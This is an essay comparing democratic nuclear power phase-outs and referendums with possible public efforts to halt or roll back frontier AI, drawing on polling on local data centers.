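# What nuclear power phase-outs reveal about whether democracies could roll back frontier AI

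## What a nuclear phase-out is, and what rolling back frontier AI would mean

A nuclear phase-out is a political decision to close a country's working nuclear power plants on a schedule. Italy shut its last reactors by 1990, Germany in 2023 and Taiwan in May 2025. Other democracies stopped short of a phase-out. They banned new plants but kept the old ones, paused construction for some years, or let costs rise until utilities stopped ordering reactors. In all, about a dozen democracies have turned away from nuclear power to some degree since the 1970s, and many have since at least partly reversed course.

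People who worry about artificial intelligence have taken an interest in nuclear phase-outs because they want to know whether voters could also roll back frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nuclear power was a working technology with wealthy owners and government support, and several countries still rejected it. Some writers take that as proof that a democracy can stop a technology. Others think AI differs from a power plant in so many ways that the precedent is of little use. The countries that rejected nuclear power did several quite different things, and only some of them resemble rolling back frontier AI.

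### Reactors and the ways of giving them up

A nuclear power plant generates electricity by splitting atoms of a heavy element, usually uranium, in a controlled reaction. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine. The plant can run day and night in any weather, and it emits no carbon dioxide while running. The Almaraz plant in western Spain has two reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. Together they supply more than 7% of the electricity Spain consumes, enough for four million homes, according to *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026) from the industry news service World Nuclear News.

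Most of the cost of nuclear power comes before the plant produces anything. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) collects the American figures. The US Energy Information Administration estimated construction at $7,030 per kilowatt before interest, against $1,201 for a gas plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore costs about $7 billion, plus interest over a long construction period. Fuel is a small expense, since uranium has about 10,000 times the energy density of fossil fuels. The investment bank Lazard put electricity from a new American reactor at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, and from an existing one at $29. A country therefore gives up some of its cheapest electricity when it closes running reactors, but expensive electricity when it forbids new ones.

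Austria never started using nuclear power. It built a complete plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but in 1978 its voters narrowly refused to let the plant open. The Philippines also finished a reactor, at Bataan, that never ran. Both plants became destinations for technical tours, according to a mid-2026 column in the trade journal NEI Magazine.

Switzerland chose a new-build ban, which forbids new reactors but lets existing ones run. Voters approved it in 2017 and will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. A moratorium is milder because it stops new permits or construction only temporarily. Swiss voters adopted a ten-year moratorium in 1990.

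A phase-out in the strict sense is a scheduled closure, and the schedule usually uses dates that already exist. The Taiwanese government that took office in 2016 planned to retire all six of the country's reactors as their 40-year operating licenses ran out, so nobody had to seize a plant or cut a license short (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Belgium's 2003 phase-out law originally set the closure of its two oldest reactors for their 40th anniversaries (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). No AI model or data center has an operating license that expires after 40 years, so a government that wanted to schedule closures for frontier AI would have to create the dates itself.

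Closures caused by cost are the hardest kind to classify, because often nobody has decided to leave nuclear power. The United States never held a national vote to do so. AI Impacts counts only two completed American reactors among those begun since 1978, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and blames safety rules that grew stricter while plants were under construction. Later, cheap shale gas caused some sound American plants to close early. Such closures count as nuclear exits only to the extent that political decisions raised the costs. Lithuania is an even odder case, because it shut its Ignalina plant to meet a condition of European Union membership.

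Reversing a phase-out in law also doesn't by itself bring reactors back. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, reported for the Associated Press that the law Italy's Senate passed in September authorizes no reactor. It gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. Taiwan's November 2026 referendum likewise restarts no reactors by itself. The last column of the table therefore gives the status of both the law and the reactors. The shares are rounded, and the early ones are approximate.

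| Country | Decision | Nuclear share of electricity then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978, vote against opening its one plant | None | Nuclear power illegal, per AI Impacts |
| United States | No national decision; almost no construction starts after 1978 | About 12% | Reactors running, no national plan to close them |
| Sweden | 1980, vote for eventual closure | About 27% | Reactors running; phase-out abandoned, per NEI Magazine |
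| Italy | 1987, referendum | Under 5% | No reactors; law prepares rules for new ones, per Zampano |
| Belgium | 2003, phase-out law | About 55% | Five of seven reactors closed, two to run until 2035; law repealed in 2025, per World Nuclear News |
| Germany | 2011, phase-out after an earlier one lapsed | About 22% | No reactors since 2023, per NEI Magazine |
| Japan | 2011, shutdown of the fleet after Fukushima | 25–30% | Some reactors back in service; proposal to replace up to 14 by 2040, per NEI Magazine |
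| Taiwan | 2016, phase-out policy | About 13% | No reactors running; about 62% voted for nuclear power in November, per World Nuclear News |
| South Korea | 2017, phase-out policy | About 27% | Reactors running; phase-out abandoned, per NEI Magazine |
| Switzerland | 2017, new-build ban | About a third | Reactors running; vote on the ban in February 2027, per Swissinfo |
| Spain | 2019, closure schedule | About 20% | Seven reactors running; first closures moved to 2030, last still 2035, per World Nuclear News |

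Spain is arguably the only country still carrying out a phase-out of working reactors, as NEI Magazine's columnist observes with some satisfaction.

The column of shares is more suggestive. Austria, Italy, Germany and Taiwan have no working reactors today, and all four drew less than a quarter of their electricity from nuclear power when they decided to phase it out. Sweden, Belgium, Switzerland, South Korea and Japan drew a quarter or more, and none of them has permanently closed its whole fleet, though Belgium has closed five of its seven reactors. Eleven countries are too few to prove that dependence protects a technology. The German share is also uncertain, because AI Impacts gives the 2010 figure as 30% in one passage and about 20% in another. If the pattern is real, a country that considers rolling back frontier AI while it still uses little AI may be more likely to finish the job than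 one that waits.

### What there is to roll back in AI

Frontier AI has a physical side that looks a little like the nuclear industry and a digital side that looks nothing like it.

The physical side is the infrastructure, which consists of AI chips, the data centers that house them and their power supply. The chips carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and a large data center holds tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The biggest sites draw about a gigawatt, which is what one of the Almaraz reactors produces. The computing power this infrastructure provides is called compute.

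Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, which happens once for each version of a model, they run huge quantities of text and other data through the chips, often for weeks or months, and adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users, for as long as anyone uses it. Both can take place on the same chips, so a rule that restricts only one of them needs inspectors who can tell them apart.

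Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. The comparison with nuclear power does not hold here, as researchers who favor it recognize. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Sastry and colleagues that treats chips somewhat as arms controllers treat uranium, as a tangible input from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

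Voters who wanted less of all this could ask for four different things.

They could ask for no new large data centers, which would amount to a new-build ban. Existing sites would still train and run models, and their owners could often install newer chips, so frontier AI might keep growing for some time.

They could ask for no larger training runs, with a legal limit on the compute a developer may use to train one model. New data centers could still open to serve users, and today's models would stay available. The main weakness of a limit is that better algorithms could still produce more capable models with the same compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want something stricter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*,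 they describe a ban on research toward more capable AI. They write that even this ban could leave current chatbots running, though ChatGPT would change less often. How many services could continue would depend on how well governments could verify that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger models.

A demand to close existing capacity, the counterpart of a nuclear phase-out, goes further. Governments would order data centers to shut down or switch off some of their chips, leaving less compute for both training and inference. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest putting kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures in large data centers, much as engineers design reactors for rapid shutdown. They intend these measures for emergencies and do not think such switches would solve the problem alone. Closing a data center also leaves the model weights intact, and an owner could load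 them onto chips somewhere else.

Voters could also ask companies to withdraw existing models. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can stop offering the model and delete the file. If the company has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies on computers the company doesn't know about, a problem that doesn't arise when a reactor is shut down.

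A ban on new data centers and a ceiling on training runs would at most halt frontier AI, stopping its growth but leaving existing systems in service. Closing capacity and withdrawing models would be a rollback, because less frontier AI would remain than before. Among the nuclear cases, Switzerland's ban on new reactors and the American lull in reactor construction are evidence about halts, while Italy, Germany and Taiwan are evidence about rollbacks. The American case therefore doesn't show that democracies could reduce AI.

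The line between a halt and a rollback is less firm for AI than for reactors in one respect. A reactor lasts 40 years or more, so a ban on new reactors can leave a country's nuclear output untouched for decades. Data center owners replace their chips after a few years. A ban on new data centers would allow those replacements, but a ban on new chips would start as a halt and become a rollback as the old chips wore out.

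### Who has drawn the comparison

Jeffrey Heninger, who has also argued that a long pause in AI would be historically ordinary, wrote AI Impacts' case study on nuclear power. The study is part of a series on what AI Impacts calls resisted technological temptations, in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Heninger sorts countries into four groups. France embraced nuclear power. The United States uses it, but regulation has made new plants prohibitively expensive. Germany chose to close its plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Italy has rejected nuclear power for decades. Heninger concludes from these cases that technological development is not inevitable, and that small groups can block single projects and then grow into national movements.

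The conclusion is sound as far as it goes, but the grouping reflects where countries stood in March 2023, not their earlier decisions. Sweden appears beside France as a heavy user, although its voters had backed a phase-out in 1980. The four groups are not fixed types, since countries often move between them. The definition also fits awkwardly, because Germans who lived near a reactor would have suffered directly from an accident, so their refusal was at least partly self-protection. An AI company that forgoes a profitable model for the sake of strangers fits the definition much better than an electorate does.

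Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear power for a narrower purpose. They think the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through regulation, and they regret it and would happily see more reactors. But they argue that a society that can throttle something as useful as cheap electricity can also throttle something that threatens everyone. They grant the objection that people feared reactors because of the bomb, whereas they know AI through friendly tools such as ChatGPT, at least for now. They reply that the obstacle is then a public that does not understand the danger, not an inability to control technology. This concedes a good deal, because if fear drove the restrictions on nuclear power, those cases are evidence of what frightened electorates do, and it remains open whether an electorate that uses AI every day will become frightened enough.

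Scholars of AI governance have mostly looked at parts of nuclear history other than phase-outs. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and selected 43. One set covers the early years of the atomic bomb and the first failed attempts at international control. A second covers strategy between rival powers, and a third covers treaties and institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world. Power plants appear almost entirely in a fourth set, on domestic safety regulation, which draws on US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversight, nuclear liability law and the industry's incident reporting. Those studies are about running a hazardous industry safely, and none of the lessons Hatz reports comes from a country that decided to do without nuclear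 power. The search terms may be part of the reason, since the examples Hatz gives include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but nothing specific to the politics of power plants.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who think nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare. Hatz argues that a precedent can supply concepts or make it possible to discuss drastic proposals even if the two cases aren't closely alike, and that we can learn from a policy that would fail for AI by seeing why it would fail. The same defense applies to comparisons with nuclear phase-outs.

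When a government limits its nuclear weapons, it worries about what rival governments will do, but its citizens lose nothing that they use at home. Closing a power plant takes away a product with paying customers, and the government also faces owners who may sue and workers who vote. Almaraz alone employs about 4,000 people. Frontier AI is a product of that kind. The literature on weapons is about whether rivals can verify each other's restraint, whereas a phase-out depends on whether a single electorate will give up something useful and keep to the decision through price rises and changes of government.

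Power plants are a poor guide to what happens abroad, a subject on which the weapons literature is strong. Electricity is the same whatever generates it, and Zampano notes that after closing its own reactors, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear electricity from its neighbors. A country that closed its data centers could similarly import AI over the internet, so its voters would still have AI after the buildings were gone.

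## How opposition to nuclear power became government policy

Most campaigns against nuclear power started with people who opposed a plant near their homes. To change national policy, campaigners needed either a party that would take up their cause or a referendum, and success usually took more than a decade. In Germany they worked through parties alone, and the country closed all its reactors without a national referendum.

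### Germany: from a building site to a majority in parliament

In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in southwestern Germany. Police cleared the site, but days later about 28,000 people retook it, some from Austria, Switzerland and France. Farmers, many of them conservative, protested alongside left-wing students from the cities. The plant was never built. AI Impacts traces Germany's national anti-nuclear organizations, including the Green Party, to that protest.

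The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 with less than 6% of the vote. Proportional representation gave them seats, so a larger party might one day need their support. Rising costs were already helping to stop new construction, and no German reactor was started after 1982. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, the Social Democrats also backed a phase-out, but they remained in opposition for twelve more years. The phase-out became government policy only after the Social Democrats and Greens won a majority together in 1998, 23 years after the protests at Wyhl.

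Angela Merkel, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2005, opposed the phase-out. In autumn 2010 her coalition extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline. Later that month, after almost 58 years in power, the Christian Democrats lost control of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, and a Green became its premier. On 30 June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the last reactors by the end of 2022. Most of the 79 belonged to the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit.

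Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk. Her party had also just lost one of its safest states, and there is no way to tell how much each influenced her decision. It helped that Germany had already had a phase-out law for eight years before she weakened it, so in 2011 her government could return to a plan that the utilities and the other parties knew well.

### Italy: a vote on planning rules becomes a phase-out

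Italian opponents of nuclear power could use building permits to obstruct new plants. A 1973 law gave regions and municipalities a say in where power plants went. The government hoped this would speed up construction, but local councils withheld their permits, as Labbate (2025) recounts in *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano*, drawing on ministers' papers and parliamentary records. A 1975 law gave regions fifty days to propose at least two sites, after which parliament could choose for them, but councils kept refusing. In 1983 parliament allowed a committee of ministers to pick the sites wherever regions and municipalities did nothing, and it offered money to communities near the new plants. Nuclear plants also cost about twice as much as fossil-fuel plants of the same capacity, so the state utility, Enel, kept building plants that burned oil.

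In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal the two 1983 measures, the ministers' power to choose sites and the payments to host communities. A third question was whether to repeal Enel's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. According to *Referendum popolari*, the official record of the Interior Ministry's Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali, 80.6% voted to repeal the power over sites, 79.7% the payments and 71.9% Enel's right to work abroad. Turnout was 65%.

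None of the three questions concerned the plants already running. Labbate stresses that they did not expressly propose giving up nuclear power, though some politicians and members of the public read them that way. The government then halted plants it had already approved and wound down the ones in use, as the historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg writes on the Environment & Society Portal. Politicians took a vote to remove the tools for overriding local refusal to mean the end of nuclear power.

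Hardenberg thinks they wanted quick political gains. Fear of the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl had built support for the referendum. The Socialists, who were in government, and the Communists, who were not, had traditionally favored nuclear power, but both joined the campaign against it. The Christian Democrats, the largest governing party, feared losing votes and let their supporters vote as they chose. But the Socialists' switch was less sudden than it looks. Labbate shows that they had abstained on the nuclear part of the national energy plan in 1977, and that some of their leading figures proposed a three-year moratorium in 1979. They were still divided in 1985, when the government of the Socialist Bettino Craxi promised to speed up energy projects.

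### Austria: a close vote on a finished plant

Austria held a referendum in November 1978 on opening its nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, before any of the accidents that made nuclear power notorious. The plant was ready, and licensing authorities would ordinarily have decided whether to start it. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share the responsibility. That party had backed the plant until 1977, when it changed course, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, from the audio guide of the House of Austrian History (hdgö). Kreisky then tried to win over individual conservative members of parliament, and when that failed, he turned to a referendum (hdgö, *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*). Polls at the time showed about 60% of voters in favor of opening the plant.

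Austria could hold a referendum only on a bill that parliament had passed, so the Social Democrats wrote a bill for the purpose. Its first paragraph required a special act of parliament before any nuclear plant could start up, and its second gave the Zwentendorf plant permission to start. In the debate of 28 June 1978, the conservative speaker Felix Ermacora accused the government of pushing its responsibility onto parliament and then onto the citizens (Nationalrat, *Stenographisches Protokoll*, 1978).

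The no side won by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, a margin of 0.9 percentage points on a turnout of 64%. Opposition was strongest in Vorarlberg, in the far west, where 84% voted no. People there had campaigned for years against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border. In Zwentendorf, which had earned money from the construction, about 56% voted yes.

Conservative activists campaigned harder after Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. Many Austrians, including opponents of the plant, still believe the hint decided the result. The margin was only 30,000 votes, so even a small effect could have. But the anti-nuclear group PLAGE cites a mid-1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed opening the plant, even though Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer. A 1979 study by a research society led by a pro-nuclear Social Democrat reached a similar conclusion.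 It found that some Social Democrats who disliked the plant had stayed at home, some conservatives who liked it had voted no out of party loyalty, and the two effects had roughly canceled out.

The no vote did not itself ban nuclear power. Kreisky's circle feared that the owners would sue for an operating permit, so parliament passed a ban in December 1978. According to hdgö, governments kept exploring ways to open the plant until Chernobyl ended those plans. But according to the Zwentendorf plant's website, the owners had already agreed in March 1985, a year before Chernobyl, to liquidate the company. The accident probably made an existing decision irreversible.

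### How the choice of options shaped the answer

The table lists the main national votes. Yes shares are percentages of valid votes, and in several cases they are a poor guide to the outcome.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes share and turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Open the finished plant | 49.5%, turnout 64% | Ban on nuclear power |
| Switzerland, Feb. 1979 | Stricter approval of plants, with a local veto | 48.8%, turnout 50% | Milder law in May 1979 |
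| Sweden, 1980 | Three versions of a phase-out | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%, turnout 76% | Twelve reactors, with closure planned by 2010 |
| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three rules that favored nuclear projects | 72–81%, turnout 65% | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Ten-year moratorium | 54.5%, turnout 40% | No new plants for ten years |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase-out | 47.1%, turnout 40% | Reactors kept running |
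| Lithuania, 2008 | Keep the Ignalina plant open for longer | 91.4%, turnout 48% | Invalid; plant closed |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the rules that allowed new plants | 94.1%, turnout 55% | Construction plans dropped |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Close each reactor after 45 years | 45.8%, turnout 45% | Reactors kept running |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Energy law with a new-build ban | 58.2%, turnout 43% | Ban in force |
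| Taiwan, 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closure | 59.5%, turnout 55% | Deadline repealed; closures continued |
| Taiwan, 2021 | Start up the unused Lungmen plant | 47.2%, turnout 41% | Plant stayed shut |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant | 74.2%, turnout 30% | Invalid |

Every option in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power led to a phase-out, according to the ballot texts reproduced in the statistics office's official report, *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (Statistiska centralbyrån, 1980). Options 1 and 2 had the same text on the front, which said that Sweden would phase out nuclear power at a rate that protected jobs and prosperity, and until then would use no more than the twelve reactors that were running, ready or under construction. Only six were in service, so both options allowed the country to double its fleet first. Option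 2 had extra text on the back about saving energy and putting nuclear plants in public ownership, which let the Social Democrats campaign separately from the Conservatives, who backed option 1. Option 3 would have closed the six working reactors within ten years and kept the others from starting.

In Sweden's referendum, option 2 beat option 3 by 22,433 votes out of 4.8 million. Almost 97% of voters chose some kind of phase-out, but 58% chose to run twelve reactors first. Those who wanted to keep nuclear power for good could only pick option 1 or cast a blank ballot, and 3.3% of voters cast blank ballots. *Därför linje 2*, a campaign leaflet held by the Swedish labor movement's archive (Arbetarrörelsens arkiv och bibliotek), promised to phase out nuclear power "with reason" and to use the reactors for 20 to 25 years to cut oil imports. So when parliament set 2010 as the end date, it was following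 the winning side. The commitment was still weak, because most voters had asked for closure only if it did no economic harm.

Voters can also misunderstand a yes-or-no question. In February 1979 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have made nuclear plants much harder to approve and given voters near a site a veto. It failed by 965,927 votes to 920,480. In a post-vote survey, about 15% of no voters mistakenly thought they had voted against nuclear plants, according to the database Swissvotes. Applied to the whole no vote, that would be around 145,000 people, more than three times the margin. The confusion may not have changed the outcome, because some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake and the initiative also needed a majority of cantons, which it missed by 9 to 14. Swissvotes' *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979* includes a chapter on individual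 mistaken votes.

In May 1979 a milder revision of the Swiss atomic law passed with 68.9%. According to Swissvotes, moderate critics of nuclear power saw it as an improvement on the existing law, which gave politicians no influence over permits. The Swiss made similar choices later. In 1990 they accepted a moratorium and rejected a phase-out on the same day. In 2016, five years after Fukushima, they rejected a proposal to close reactors after 45 years, which would have shut three of the country's five reactors in 2017. Six months later they accepted a ban on new reactors, in a package with subsidies for renewable energy. These four votes over 27 years are a small sample from a single country, but they suggest that an electorate can be willing to stop a technology from expanding while repeatedly refusing to roll it back.

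A referendum on frontier AI could easily be written as badly as Sweden's referendum on nuclear power. If every option promised to reduce AI "as far as the economy allows", a large majority would choose a reduction, but nobody would know what they had asked for. If the only options were closing data centers and changing nothing, voters who wanted to limit future training runs would have to abstain or vote for something they did not want.

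### Turnout thresholds

Opponents can defeat a referendum by staying at home in countries where the result counts only if enough people vote. In Italy, a vote to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part. According to the official record, all 24 repeal questions put to Italians between 1997 and 2009 failed because turnout was too low. The vocational training organization CNOS-FAP calculates that yes was ahead in 96% of the Italian repeal votes that missed the threshold. Opponents had worked out that abstaining was better than voting no.

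Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, wanted to build reactors again. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum against the plan, and the vote was due in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The government tried to cancel the vote with a decree that introduced a moratorium on new plants. Berlusconi said the decree was meant to avoid the vote until the fear after Fukushima had died down, the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported. Stella Bianchi, environment spokeswoman for the opposition Democratic Party, said the decree repealed nothing and only paused the plans briefly. At the start of June, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, applied the referendum question to the new decree, according to the Constitutional Court's ruling on the case. The Constitutional Court then declared the reworded question clear, consistent and unambiguous.

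Turnout reached 54.8%, and 94% voted to repeal. That share was so high mostly because opponents stayed away, but the 25.6 million yes votes were 50.9% of the electorate, so the result would have been valid even if every opponent had abstained. It's less clear that Fukushima was responsible. The left-wing daily l'Unità (2011) reported that polls taken before the tsunami already showed the vote passing the turnout threshold, helped by a popular question on the same ballot about public water services.

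In Lithuania and Taiwan, majorities voted for nuclear power in referendums that failed to meet legal thresholds. In October 2008, more than 91% of those voting in Lithuania chose to keep the Ignalina plant running, but turnout was 48.4%, just short of the required half. Taiwan requires yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters. In August 2025, three months after the last reactor closed, 4.34 million people voted to restart the Maanshan plant and 1.51 million voted against, but the proposal needed about 5 million yes votes. Taiwanese voters had also chosen in 2018 to remove the 2025 closing date from the electricity law. That vote had little effect while the party that wanted the phase-out stayed in office. The government deleted the date but still closed each reactor when its license ran out.

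### South Korea's panel of citizens

In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel, rather than voters in an election or referendum, whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in had won the presidency that May after promising to move away from nuclear power and cancel both reactors, whose construction was already more than a quarter complete. Instead of cancelling them, Moon paused the work, and the government promised to respect the panel's decision.

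An independent committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and drew a panel of 500 from those willing to take part. It balanced the panel for sex, age and existing opinion on the two reactors. Over about a month the panelists studied a booklet and online lectures with arguments from both sides. In October 471 of them completed a three-day meeting, where they questioned experts and talked in small groups. The committee polled the panelists during the process.

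At first, 36.6% of the panelists wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. Before the final meeting, 44.7% wanted to finish them and 30.7% wanted to cancel. When the panelists had to choose at the end, 59.5% were for finishing and 40.5% against. Support for finishing the reactors grew most among people in their twenties and thirties. But 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in the long run, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. In line with both answers, Moon's government went ahead with the reactors and kept its policy of building no others, which a later government abandoned.

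The panelists decided separately on the half-built reactors and on the direction of national policy, which Swedish voters could not do in 1980. The process was not entirely neutral, because the government had chosen the narrow question and the billions of dollars already spent on the two reactors favored finishing them. Still, of the procedures democracies have used on nuclear power, this one would be the simplest to copy for AI, because it needs no party, threshold or constitutional change. A government could give a few hundred people time and good information, then ask them whether a particular data center should go ahead and, separately, whether the country should want more of them.

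### The same accident in Germany, France and Britain

Fukushima was a severe accident with few direct radiation deaths. Japan's government has confirmed one, according to AI Impacts. Britain and Germany each got about a fifth of their electricity from nuclear power, but they responded differently to the accident. Germany passed a law to close its nuclear plants within four months. Britain's government asked its chief nuclear inspector for a review, concluded from it that there was no reason to shut plants, and went ahead with a list of eight sites for new ones.

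*How Natural Disasters Can Affect Environmental Concerns, Risk Aversion, and Even Politics* (Goebel, Krekel et al., 2015) compares household surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. After Fukushima, worry about the environment rose significantly among Germans, and more of them described themselves as very averse to risk. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors. Germans' worry fell again after the government closed the oldest plants, especially among women, Green supporters and people who lived near those plants. So the policy that followed public opinion in 2011 also changed it, which may partly explain why the decision held.

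Institutions widened the gap between Britain and Germany. Britain elects its parliament district by district, so a party with 6% of the vote spread evenly across the country wins almost no seats. The Greens had one in 2011. The Liberal Democrats had long opposed new reactors, but in 2010 they joined a coalition with the pro-nuclear Conservatives on terms that allowed new plants without public subsidy. Labour, the main opposition party, also wanted reactors. British voters alarmed by Fukushima therefore had no large party to turn to, while Germans could turn to the Social Democrats or the Greens in a state election two weeks after the accident.

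France was harder to move for another reason. It made about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. The government had announced the reactor program in the 1970s without public or parliamentary debate, and protests had never had much success. A demonstrator died at the Malville reactor site in 1977, and construction continued. Fukushima had some effect, though. The Socialists made an agreement with the Greens before the 2012 elections and won with a promise to cut the nuclear share to half by 2025. France closed one plant, in 2020, and gave up the target. The Greens were a small party in the governing majority and could not get the promise carried out against an industry on which the whole country relied.

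### Do accidents cause exits?

Accidents alone do not explain why countries gave up nuclear power. Austria voted against opening its plant in 1978, before any serious, publicly known accident at a commercial reactor. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came in March 1979, almost five months after the Austrian vote and more than five weeks after nearly half of Swiss voters had backed the strict initiative. The accident strengthened opposition in many countries, and in Sweden it pushed the Social Democrats to agree to a referendum within days. It did not lead to a national exit in the United States, where AI Impacts observes that anti-nuclear groups could not defeat the technology in national politics even after the accident.

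Accidents outside the nuclear industry could also alarm people about nuclear power. In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso, near Milan, leaked a toxic cloud that poisoned residents and killed thousands of animals. According to Labbate, Italian anti-nuclear campaigners used the leak to show what an accident at a nuclear plant might do. He considers the leak decisive for their movement.

The rival explanation is that an accident leads a country to abandon nuclear power only where an anti-nuclear movement and a political party are ready to push for it. Germany's history fits this explanation well. Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Fukushima, and its fallout reached Bavaria. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party in parliament in 1986, but pro-nuclear parties governed until 1998, and no reactor closed under a national phase-out in those years. When the Fukushima accident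 happened, the government could lose office over nuclear power and had an old phase-out plan it could use.

Opposition depended even less on an accident where people associated nuclear power with a hated regime. Lovering, a supporter of nuclear power, describes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* how the Philippines' Bataan plant came to stand for the corruption of Ferdinand Marcos's dictatorship. The new government mothballed the plant two months after Marcos fell in 1986, and Chernobyl was the final push. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang had built reactors under authoritarian rule, and local people had little say. Lovering notes that when the country became a democracy, the Democratic Progressive Party made opposition to nuclear power part of its identity. The party was responsible for the 2016 phase-out.

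The accident happened in Japan, but no large party there was prepared for a permanent exit. The country's reactors went offline one by one over the next fourteen months, largely because they had stopped for routine inspections and local politicians would not approve their restart. A pro-nuclear government then returned to office, and some reactors restarted.

How prepared a country's anti-nuclear movement already was explains phase-outs better than accidents do, but researchers can easily overlook equally prepared movements in countries that kept nuclear power. Italy also doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because large parties there changed sides within months of Chernobyl, once they saw that opposing nuclear power would win votes. The accident gave hesitant politicians a reason to commit. A more careful claim would be that accidents matter most where politicians can lose office over them,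 usually because of a long-standing anti-nuclear movement.

People who work on AI risk often call an accident that alarms the public but falls short of catastrophe a "warning shot". AI Impacts compares Fukushima to one and concludes that the public and politicians can react decisively to such an event, though not always wisely. Germany did react decisively, but Britain and France had the same warning and did not respond as Germany did. If nuclear power is any guide, an AI accident in a country where no party wants to shrink the industry would lead to an official review and perhaps some new safety rules. Campaigners who wanted more would need a party's support and a detailed proposal before the accident happened.

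## How voters have treated AI and data centers so far

American opponents of AI have quickly repeated the early stages of the campaign against nuclear power. Over about a year, local campaigns against data centers grew into a theme of the November 2026 midterm elections, and many Democratic candidates adopted their demands. Most evidence on how voters treat AI comes from the United States. It shows strong resistance to new data centers near people's homes, but much weaker signs that voters want less AI.

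### Polls on data centers near home

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, and 48% strongly opposed it. On a similarly worded question, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, though that was long after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that only 27% of voters in a June Echelon Insights poll would support an AI data center in their community, the lowest support for any project listed, including a nuclear plant.

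The comparison is weaker evidence that democracies will roll back frontier AI than it seems. Most Americans would oppose a nuclear plant nearby, yet the country has no plan to close its existing reactors.

Other pollsters got very different figures. Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises leading AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between 10 and 20 May. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38% of them would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition at 61% among 1,320 adult citizens in early summer, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. In a June Ipsos poll, 57% were against a local data center and 14% were content with one, according to Volcovici and Lange at Reuters.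 In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. Support fell from 37% in January to 24% in July, as btw.media reports.

The last column of the table leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or had no opinion.

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Where the data center would be | Against | For | Against, among those who took a side |
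|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| February–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In their area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| March | Gallup | In their local area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| May | Milltown Partners, per Axios | Near home | 34% | 38% | 47% |
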